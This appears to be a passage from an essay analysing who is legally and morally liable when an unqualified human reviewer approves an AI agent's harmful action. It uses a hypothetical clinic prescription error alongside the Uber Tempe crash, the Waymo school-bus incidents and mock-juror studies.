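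Companies will often need to keep the records for longer than six months. If a company finds most payment errors in its annual audit, it should keep the records at least until that audit is over. Keeping them forever also has drawbacks, because they contain customers' personal data and a minute-by-minute account of how reviewers work. Reviewers should know what the company records and be able to add a note when conditions prevent a proper check. If managers used the timings to demand faster approvals, they would leave reviewers too little time for a proper check, which is a problem the records are meant to expose.

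## Deciding who answers for harm after an unqualified review

A good record shows who approved an action, but it does not settle who must compensate the person the action hurt. Suppose a clinic's AI agent renews prescriptions. One patient takes a weekly arthritis drug that is dangerous if taken daily, and the agent proposes a daily dose. Because the dose has changed, the software asks for approval. The request goes to a clerk who books appointments and has no clinical training. She approves it, and the patient suffers an injury that a court values at $200,000.

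The clinic hired the clerk as a contractor through a staffing platform, and a software company developed the agent. The patient could sue any or all of them, mostly for negligence. A patient who claims malpractice in the United States or Germany generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). American law varies by state, but its common principles are enough to show where each claim is strong or weak.

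### The clerk

A doctor or pharmacist must act as a competent member of the profession would in the circumstances. Whether a court would hold the clerk to that standard depends partly on what she claimed to be. Under section 299A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, anyone who undertakes professional work must show the skill normal in that profession, unless they have claimed to have more or less. The clerk never claimed to be a pharmacist, and the clinic knew she wasn't one.

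A court would therefore be more likely to ask what a reasonable clerk would have done, and a reasonable clerk would have said she couldn't judge the dose. The patient's best argument is that the clerk answered a question she knew she wasn't qualified to answer. That argument is weaker if the clinic had told her to clear these requests, or if the screen showed only "Dose updated. Confirm?", since she may not have realised that anyone was relying on her to check the dose.

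A reviewer's lack of a licence might not prove negligence. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman claimed that treatment by a chiropractor with no medical licence had paralysed her. New York's highest court held that the missing licence was not evidence of negligence, so she had to show that he had lacked the proper skill or care. New York later changed this rule by statute, but the reasoning still matters elsewhere because it distinguishes being unqualified from doing the work badly.

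Even if the patient won, the clerk probably couldn't pay $200,000.

### The clinic

If the clerk were an employee, the clinic would be liable for her negligence at work even if it had done nothing wrong itself. The patient would have to prove that the clerk was negligent and that she approved the dose in the course of her job.

This rule works badly when an employer gives a reviewer a task she can't do properly. The less chance the clerk had of making the right decision, the harder it is to call her negligent, and if she wasn't negligent, the clinic isn't liable on her behalf. The patient should therefore also claim that the clinic itself was negligent, which doesn't require showing that the clerk was at fault. For instance, the clinic may have been negligent in letting dose questions reach someone who couldn't answer them.

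A business is usually not liable for the negligence of an independent contractor, but it can be liable for choosing the contractor carelessly. Section 411 of the Restatement applies this liability to work that risks physical harm unless done skilfully, and to duties the business owes to others. The patient would have to prove that checking doses was work of this kind, that the clerk was not competent to do it, that the clinic failed to take reasonable care in choosing her, and that her incompetence caused the injury.

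The first three points look easy to prove here. The last depends on why the clerk approved the dose, because the official commentary on section 411 limits liability to harm caused by the defect that made the choice of reviewer careless. If she approved it because she didn't understand it, the claim falls within that limit. If she approved it because she was reading a text message, the claim may fail, since a pharmacist might have made the same mistake.

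Section 411 also assumes that a person or company chose the contractor, but here the agent picked the clerk from a list, so the clinic might argue that it never chose her for this task. California no longer allows one version of that argument. Frankfurt Kurnit, an American law firm, explained in June 2026 that a state law, AB 316, has since January barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The patient still has to prove the rest of the case.

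No court appears to have ruled on who is liable when an agent chooses an unqualified reviewer. Frankfurt Kurnit says the broader question of who is responsible for an agent's actions is unsettled in the United States. In one of the closest rulings it discusses, a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for its chatbot's wrong statements about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In another, *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims go ahead on the theory that a company supplying software to screen job applicants could be liable as the employers' agent. The Canadian case suggests that the clinic could not blame its software, and the California case suggests that the software's supplier might also be liable, but neither case involved a person checking the software's work.

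### The developer

American product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts may not treat an agent as a product. If they do treat it as one, the patient could argue that the developer designed the agent badly or failed to warn the clinic about its limits. Frankfurt Kurnit expects some plaintiffs to call an agent defective because it did not require human approval for high-stakes actions. This agent did ask for approval, so the patient would have to argue that asking anyone, qualified or not, was not enough.

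Courts usually ask whether a safer design was feasible. One was feasible here, because the developer could have made the agent accept dose approvals only from accounts that the clinic had marked as belonging to licensed staff. The developer would reply that it sells to many kinds of business and that the clinic should have set up its own list of approved accounts. That reply is fair for a general office agent, but much less convincing if the developer marketed the agent for prescriptions.

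Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, suggests that courts treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This could help the patient if the agent's training data included too few drugs with weekly doses, because American law generally does not require proof of carelessness for a manufacturing defect, while most design claims depend on whether the design was reasonable.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. An agent that the clinic started using in November 2026 would therefore normally fall under the old rules from 1985.

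The patient would have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the technology makes the defect, the causal link or both excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume them, provided the patient shows they are likely. It can also presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.

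Under the directive, the developer also cannot reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to the clerk's approval, if that approval and a defect both caused the injury. But the directive covers defective products, not badly run services. If the agent worked as designed and the clinic had put a clerk on the list of dose reviewers, the patient would need a different claim against the clinic under national law.

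### The staffing platform

The platform would probably say that it only introduced the clerk to the clinic. If a court found that it employed her, it could be liable for her negligence like any other employer. Courts disagree about platform work in general. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, an opinion piece by a lawyer, notes that the UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that Uber drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage. It adds that an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. The piece argues that a person has a stronger case for being an employee when an algorithm specifies the task exactly. A clerk who can only press "approve" or "reject" has very little freedom in how she works.

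The patient could also claim that the platform was negligent. The patient would have to show that the platform took on a duty to check qualifications, such as by advertising its reviewers as vetted, and then checked them carelessly. A platform that truthfully listed the reviewer as an appointments clerk has a good defence, because the clinic or its agent chose to ask her about a drug. On a marketplace such as RentAHuman, where software can hire people, the patient may first have to find out which company was behind the agent.

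### Whether a qualified reviewer would have caught the error

The patient usually has to prove that the injury would probably not have happened without the defendant's breach, so showing that the clerk was unqualified is not enough. In the claim against the clinic, the court asks what would have happened if a pharmacist had received the request, and in the claim against the clerk, what would have happened if she had refused to answer. If the agent would have asked another clerk who approved everything, her refusal might not have prevented the injury, even though sending the request to a pharmacist would have.

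The catch rates in the running example can give a rough estimate of whether a qualified reviewer would have caught the clinic's error. Out of 100 wrong proposals, an unqualified reviewer like the clerk misses 60 and a qualified reviewer misses 10. The clerk missed this error, so it may be harder to catch than average. But even if the clerk also missed all 10 that the qualified reviewer misses, the qualified reviewer would have caught the other 50 of the clerk's 60, or 83 per cent, which is well above the 50 per cent that "probably" requires.

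Real experts may do much worse. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating in about 20 per cent of cases and very experienced ones in about 45 per cent. If an inexperienced radiologist has missed such an error, the chance that a very experienced one would have caught it is about 32 per cent if inexperienced radiologists miss every error that very experienced ones miss, and about 45 per cent if their mistakes are independent. Either way, the patient would lose, because the expert would probably have missed the error too. Some American states compensate patients for a lost chance. At 32 per cent, the patient in the medication case would receive $64,000 in those states and nothing in the others.

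Courts decide individual cases, though, so evidence about this particular error would matter more than an average. Many pharmacists would recognise a daily dose of a weekly drug but might miss a rare interaction between two drugs. If the clinic's pharmacists had caught 19 of 20 dose errors planted as a test, the patient would have strong evidence that a pharmacist would have made a difference. The same result would help the clinic if it had sent the case to a pharmacist who then missed the error.

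Herbosch argues that this kind of uncertainty is familiar, because courts already decide malpractice cases in which nobody can be sure that better treatment would have helped the patient. I think such cases are still hard to judge, because an error can look obvious once somebody has pointed it out. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that jurors who can see an abnormality for themselves are hard to persuade that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it. Hindsight would help the patient in the medication case, since jurors who know that looking up the dose takes ten seconds may overestimate how often a busy pharmacist would do it.

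### How the answer changes with the facts

| Changed fact | Who is more likely to be liable | Who is less likely to be liable |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk falsely claimed to be a pharmacist | The clerk, and the platform if it vouched for her | The clinic, if it made a reasonable check |
| The clinic's rule sent dose questions to clerks | The clinic | The clerk and the developer |
| The clinic's rule required a pharmacist, but the agent chose the clerk | The developer | The clinic, but only if it took care to enforce the rule |
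| The clerk had ten seconds to answer | Whoever set the limit | The clerk |

If the clerk claims a false credential, she can be held to the professional standard that she would otherwise avoid, but this doesn't automatically clear the clinic. Employers can usually look up an American pharmacist's licence in a public register within minutes, so a clinic that relied on an online profile would struggle to show that it took reasonable care. The clinic has a much better defence if the credential was a forgery that would have passed any ordinary check.

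If the clinic itself chose clerks to answer dose questions, the case against the clinic is simple, because the agent did what the clinic told it to and the clinic knew what clerks could do. The developer might still be liable if it knew customers were using the agent this way and gave no warning.

Liability is less clear if the agent ignored the clinic's rule. An employer generally remains liable when a human employee disobeys an instruction while doing their job, but software is not an employee, so the patient would probably have to show that the clinic failed to test or restrict the agent properly. If the clinic only wrote "ask a pharmacist" in the agent's instructions, it passed up the safer option of blocking dose approvals by anyone but a pharmacist. If it did install such a block and a software fault let the clerk approve the dose, the developer is the more obvious defendant.

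If a pharmacist would also have missed the error in ten seconds, the clinic can argue that choosing a clerk made no difference. But the patient can then argue that the ten-second limit was careless, since no clinic should expect anyone to check a dose that fast. If the developer had built the limit into the agent and the clinic couldn't change it, the patient could make the same argument against the developer too.

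When several defendants are liable, the court may have to divide the loss. Suppose it assigns 10 per cent of the fault to the clerk, 60 per cent to the clinic and 30 per cent to the developer, which has gone bankrupt. In states where each defendant owes only its own share, the patient can collect at most $140,000. In states that make each defendant liable for the whole amount, the patient can collect all $200,000 from the clinic, which then has to try to recover the other defendants' shares. Contracts between the clinic and the developer can change who finally pays, but Frankfurt Kurnit points out that they don't bind consumers. A developer could therefore require the clinic to use human reviewers and still face a claim from the patient.

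### The Uber death in Tempe

The best-known case of a person blamed for failing to catch a machine's mistake went to court but left most of these questions unanswered. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the backup driver.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* reports that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, its braking system could no longer handle the situation. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency and relied on the driver to do so. Vasquez looked back at the road about one second before the impact and began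 to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency contributed. Automation complacency, which is close to automation bias, here means that people stop watching a system that usually works. The NTSB traced all three failures to Uber's poor safety culture.

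Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also removed a safeguard by cutting the number of people in each test car from two to one, while at least one competitor used two (Fortune, 2019). The unit that tested the cars had no formal safety plan.

Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. The local prosecutor had worked with Uber, so another county's office reviewed the evidence. In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the office did not explain its reasons. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer said the decision to put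 her in the car alone made the crash "not a question of if but when", and argued that Uber should share the blame.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019), so no court decided how much the company's choices had contributed. The prosecutor's decision doesn't show this either, because criminal liability is harder to establish than civil liability, and a jury could have found Uber negligent on the same evidence.

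Unlike the clerk, who doesn't know what a safe dose is, Vasquez needed no special knowledge to watch a road, and nothing in the NTSB's findings suggests that she couldn't have done it. Section 411 would be a poor fit for her case because the harm came from inattention, although Uber's failure to supervise its drivers would still support a negligence claim. The clerk therefore has a better excuse than Vasquez had, but the clinic has less excuse than Uber because it chose an unqualified reviewer.

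### After the Austin school bus

The Waymo incident in Austin is closer to the medication case, because a remote assistant gave a wrong answer and the car acted on it. But it caused no injury, so there is no injured person to bring a negligence claim and no damage to compensate. The official inquiries are about safety rather than compensation.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its first investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove round a stopped school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the car stopped, then passed close to children getting off. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), before the software update some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would move off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop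 arm was out.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened its query into the violations that occurred after the update, and it announced the query three days later. The agency will assess whether the update was adequate and what caused those violations, so opening the query is not a finding that the update failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA has closed its earlier evaluation and replaced it with this query, and Waymo says that it has had no citations since March.

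The NTSB is still investigating the Austin incident and plans to recommend safety measures, and although it can't enforce its recommendations, companies typically adopt them (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). In January 2026, the Austin school district said it was exploring "any and all legal recourse" (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). None of these steps has produced a public ruling on who was responsible for the assistant's "No".

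If the car had hit a child, the assistant's answer would have been only part of the dispute. The family could also have argued that Waymo trained the assistant badly, that the question was ambiguous, or that the car should never have relied on one answer. Waymo might have blamed the assistant, but that would not have helped much if the assistant was an employee, because Waymo would have been liable for the assistant's negligence as well as its own. If a contractor had supplied the assistant, Waymo's choice of contractor and its own system would have mattered more.

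The recall makes causation harder to establish. The car had the updated software and waited until the assistant replied, which suggests that the reply mattered. But software had caused Waymo cars to move off too early before, so investigators need to find out whether this one would have waited if the assistant had said "Yes".

### How mock jurors treat the person who decides

Researchers can test how people judge these cases without waiting for real trials. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality, in one case bleeding in a patient's brain. Different groups read different accounts of what an AI system had found.

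| What the participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | Over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants saw how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so the differences come from what participants knew about the AI. Someone who overrules a correct AI system looks worse than someone who makes the same mistake alone. Participants became more lenient when they were told that the AI also makes mistakes.

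How the radiologist worked also affected the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who rejected a correct AI warning of bleeding. When the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the warning, 106 of 142 participants (75 per cent) sided with the patient. When the radiologist looked both before and after the warning, 74 of 140 (53 per cent) did, a difference of 22 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 11 to 33).

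Asking reviewers to record a judgement before they see the machine's may therefore protect them in court, even if it has little effect on their accuracy. The experiment can't separate the benefit of judging first from the benefit of looking twice, because the same group did both. Looking twice also takes time, and a reviewer who does it carelessly may gain legal protection without making the patient safer.

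These results give reviewers a reason to accept the machine's output. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, on radiologists' incentives: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Baird warns that patients then bear the cost of unnecessary tests. In the medication case, the same incentive could lead even a pharmacist to approve a dose she doubts.

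But following an AI system's advice may not protect a reviewer when that advice is unusual. Tacconelli and colleagues tested this by surveying 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians in 2023 and 2024. Each participant read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a chemotherapy dose, after which the patient came to harm. The advice was either the standard dose or a different one. Participants then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

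When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans rated doctors who accepted it 5.45 on average and those who rejected it 4.74. German physicians rated them 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, Americans rated accepting it 5.16 and rejecting it 5.03, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had found the same pattern among 2,000 American adults.

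Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that people judged accepting and rejecting non-standard advice as equally reasonable. This is convincing for the Americans, where the 95 per cent confidence interval rules out an advantage of more than about 0.4 points for accepting. It is less convincing for the German physicians, where the interval extends to 0.75 points, so the data can't exclude a difference as large as the one for standard doses. The physicians' judgments matter most in Germany, because courts there rely heavily on independent medical experts.

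A daily dose of a weekly drug is non-standard, so these results suggest that a doctor who approved it could expect little protection from the agent's advice. They are less relevant to the clerk, because every decision-maker in these experiments was a doctor, and participants did not have to divide the blame between the doctor, the hospital and the software company. Participants also read short written cases, without hearing lawyers argue or discussing the case with other jurors. An experiment that compared a clerk with a pharmacist, and let participants blame the clinic, would be much more useful for the clerk's case.

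### Whether anyone is morally responsible

A court can order someone to pay without deciding who deserves blame. Some philosophers think nobody deserves blame for what certain machines do. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and know enough to predict its behaviour. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. It would then be unfair to blame either of them, and the machine itself isn't a suitable target for blame. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

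In the medication case, the clinic could have known that the agent would get some doses wrong. This is true even though the developer never told the agent to prescribe a daily dose, and the clinic could not have foreseen that it would do so for this patient. In the running example, the agent errs in 3 per cent of cases, so 1,000 renewals would produce about 30 wrong proposals. The clinic did not need to predict which 30 to see that a clerk is a bad safeguard against them. Similarly, we expect employers to put suitable people in dangerous jobs even though they can't predict each mistake an employee will make.

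Matthias worries that nobody will be responsible, while Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is about blame falling on the wrong person. It draws on accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame for failures that the system's design had helped to cause. The clerk could easily end up in this position because her name is on the approval.

Vasquez deserved some of the blame, because she could have watched the road. But she may have taken too much of it. Uber had left her alone with a system that would not brake in an emergency, and she was the only one who faced a criminal charge.

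Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to prevent both problems in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using a system can understand its capabilities and possible effects on the world. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. A separate condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons, such as the reason not to poison a patient.

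The clerk doesn't meet the tracing condition, because she can't understand what the dose might do. The clinic's medical director might, if she knows how often the agent makes mistakes and who receives its questions. If nobody at the clinic or the developer meets it, they should not have put the agent to work. Tracing is therefore a useful check before deployment, but one well-informed person somewhere in the organisation is enough to satisfy it, even if that person has no power to change who receives the requests. The condition would be stronger if it also required that person to have authority to stop the agent.

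Others deny that there is a gap to fill. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that our ordinary ways of holding each other responsible are flexible enough to deal with such technology. We can ask people to explain themselves, to put things right or to accept a penalty, and these demands don't all require the same degree of control. The medical director may not deserve punishment for a dose she never saw, but she can still owe the patient an explanation and a change to the system. Herbosch similarly argues that tort law needs targeted changes to deal with AI agents, but no fundamental overhaul.

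The opinion piece published by JURIST disagrees, arguing that a generative agent with a broad goal can produce an unlawful instruction that its deployer never wrote and could not have predicted, and that no earlier tool did this routinely. This objection is strongest for crimes that require intent or knowledge, since the deployer may have had neither. It is weaker for negligence, where the patient only has to show that the clinic should have foreseen harm of this general kind.

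I think Tigard and Herbosch are mostly right about the medication case, because somebody chose to let clerks approve doses or failed to stop it. The case is harder if the clinic tested the agent well and sent the request to a rested pharmacist with enough time, and she made an honest mistake. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for that, but the same is true of some mistakes that pharmacists make without AI, and the patient could still be compensated. If the agent's wrong dose counts as a defect under the new EU rules, the developer would have to pay even if it had taken all reasonable care.
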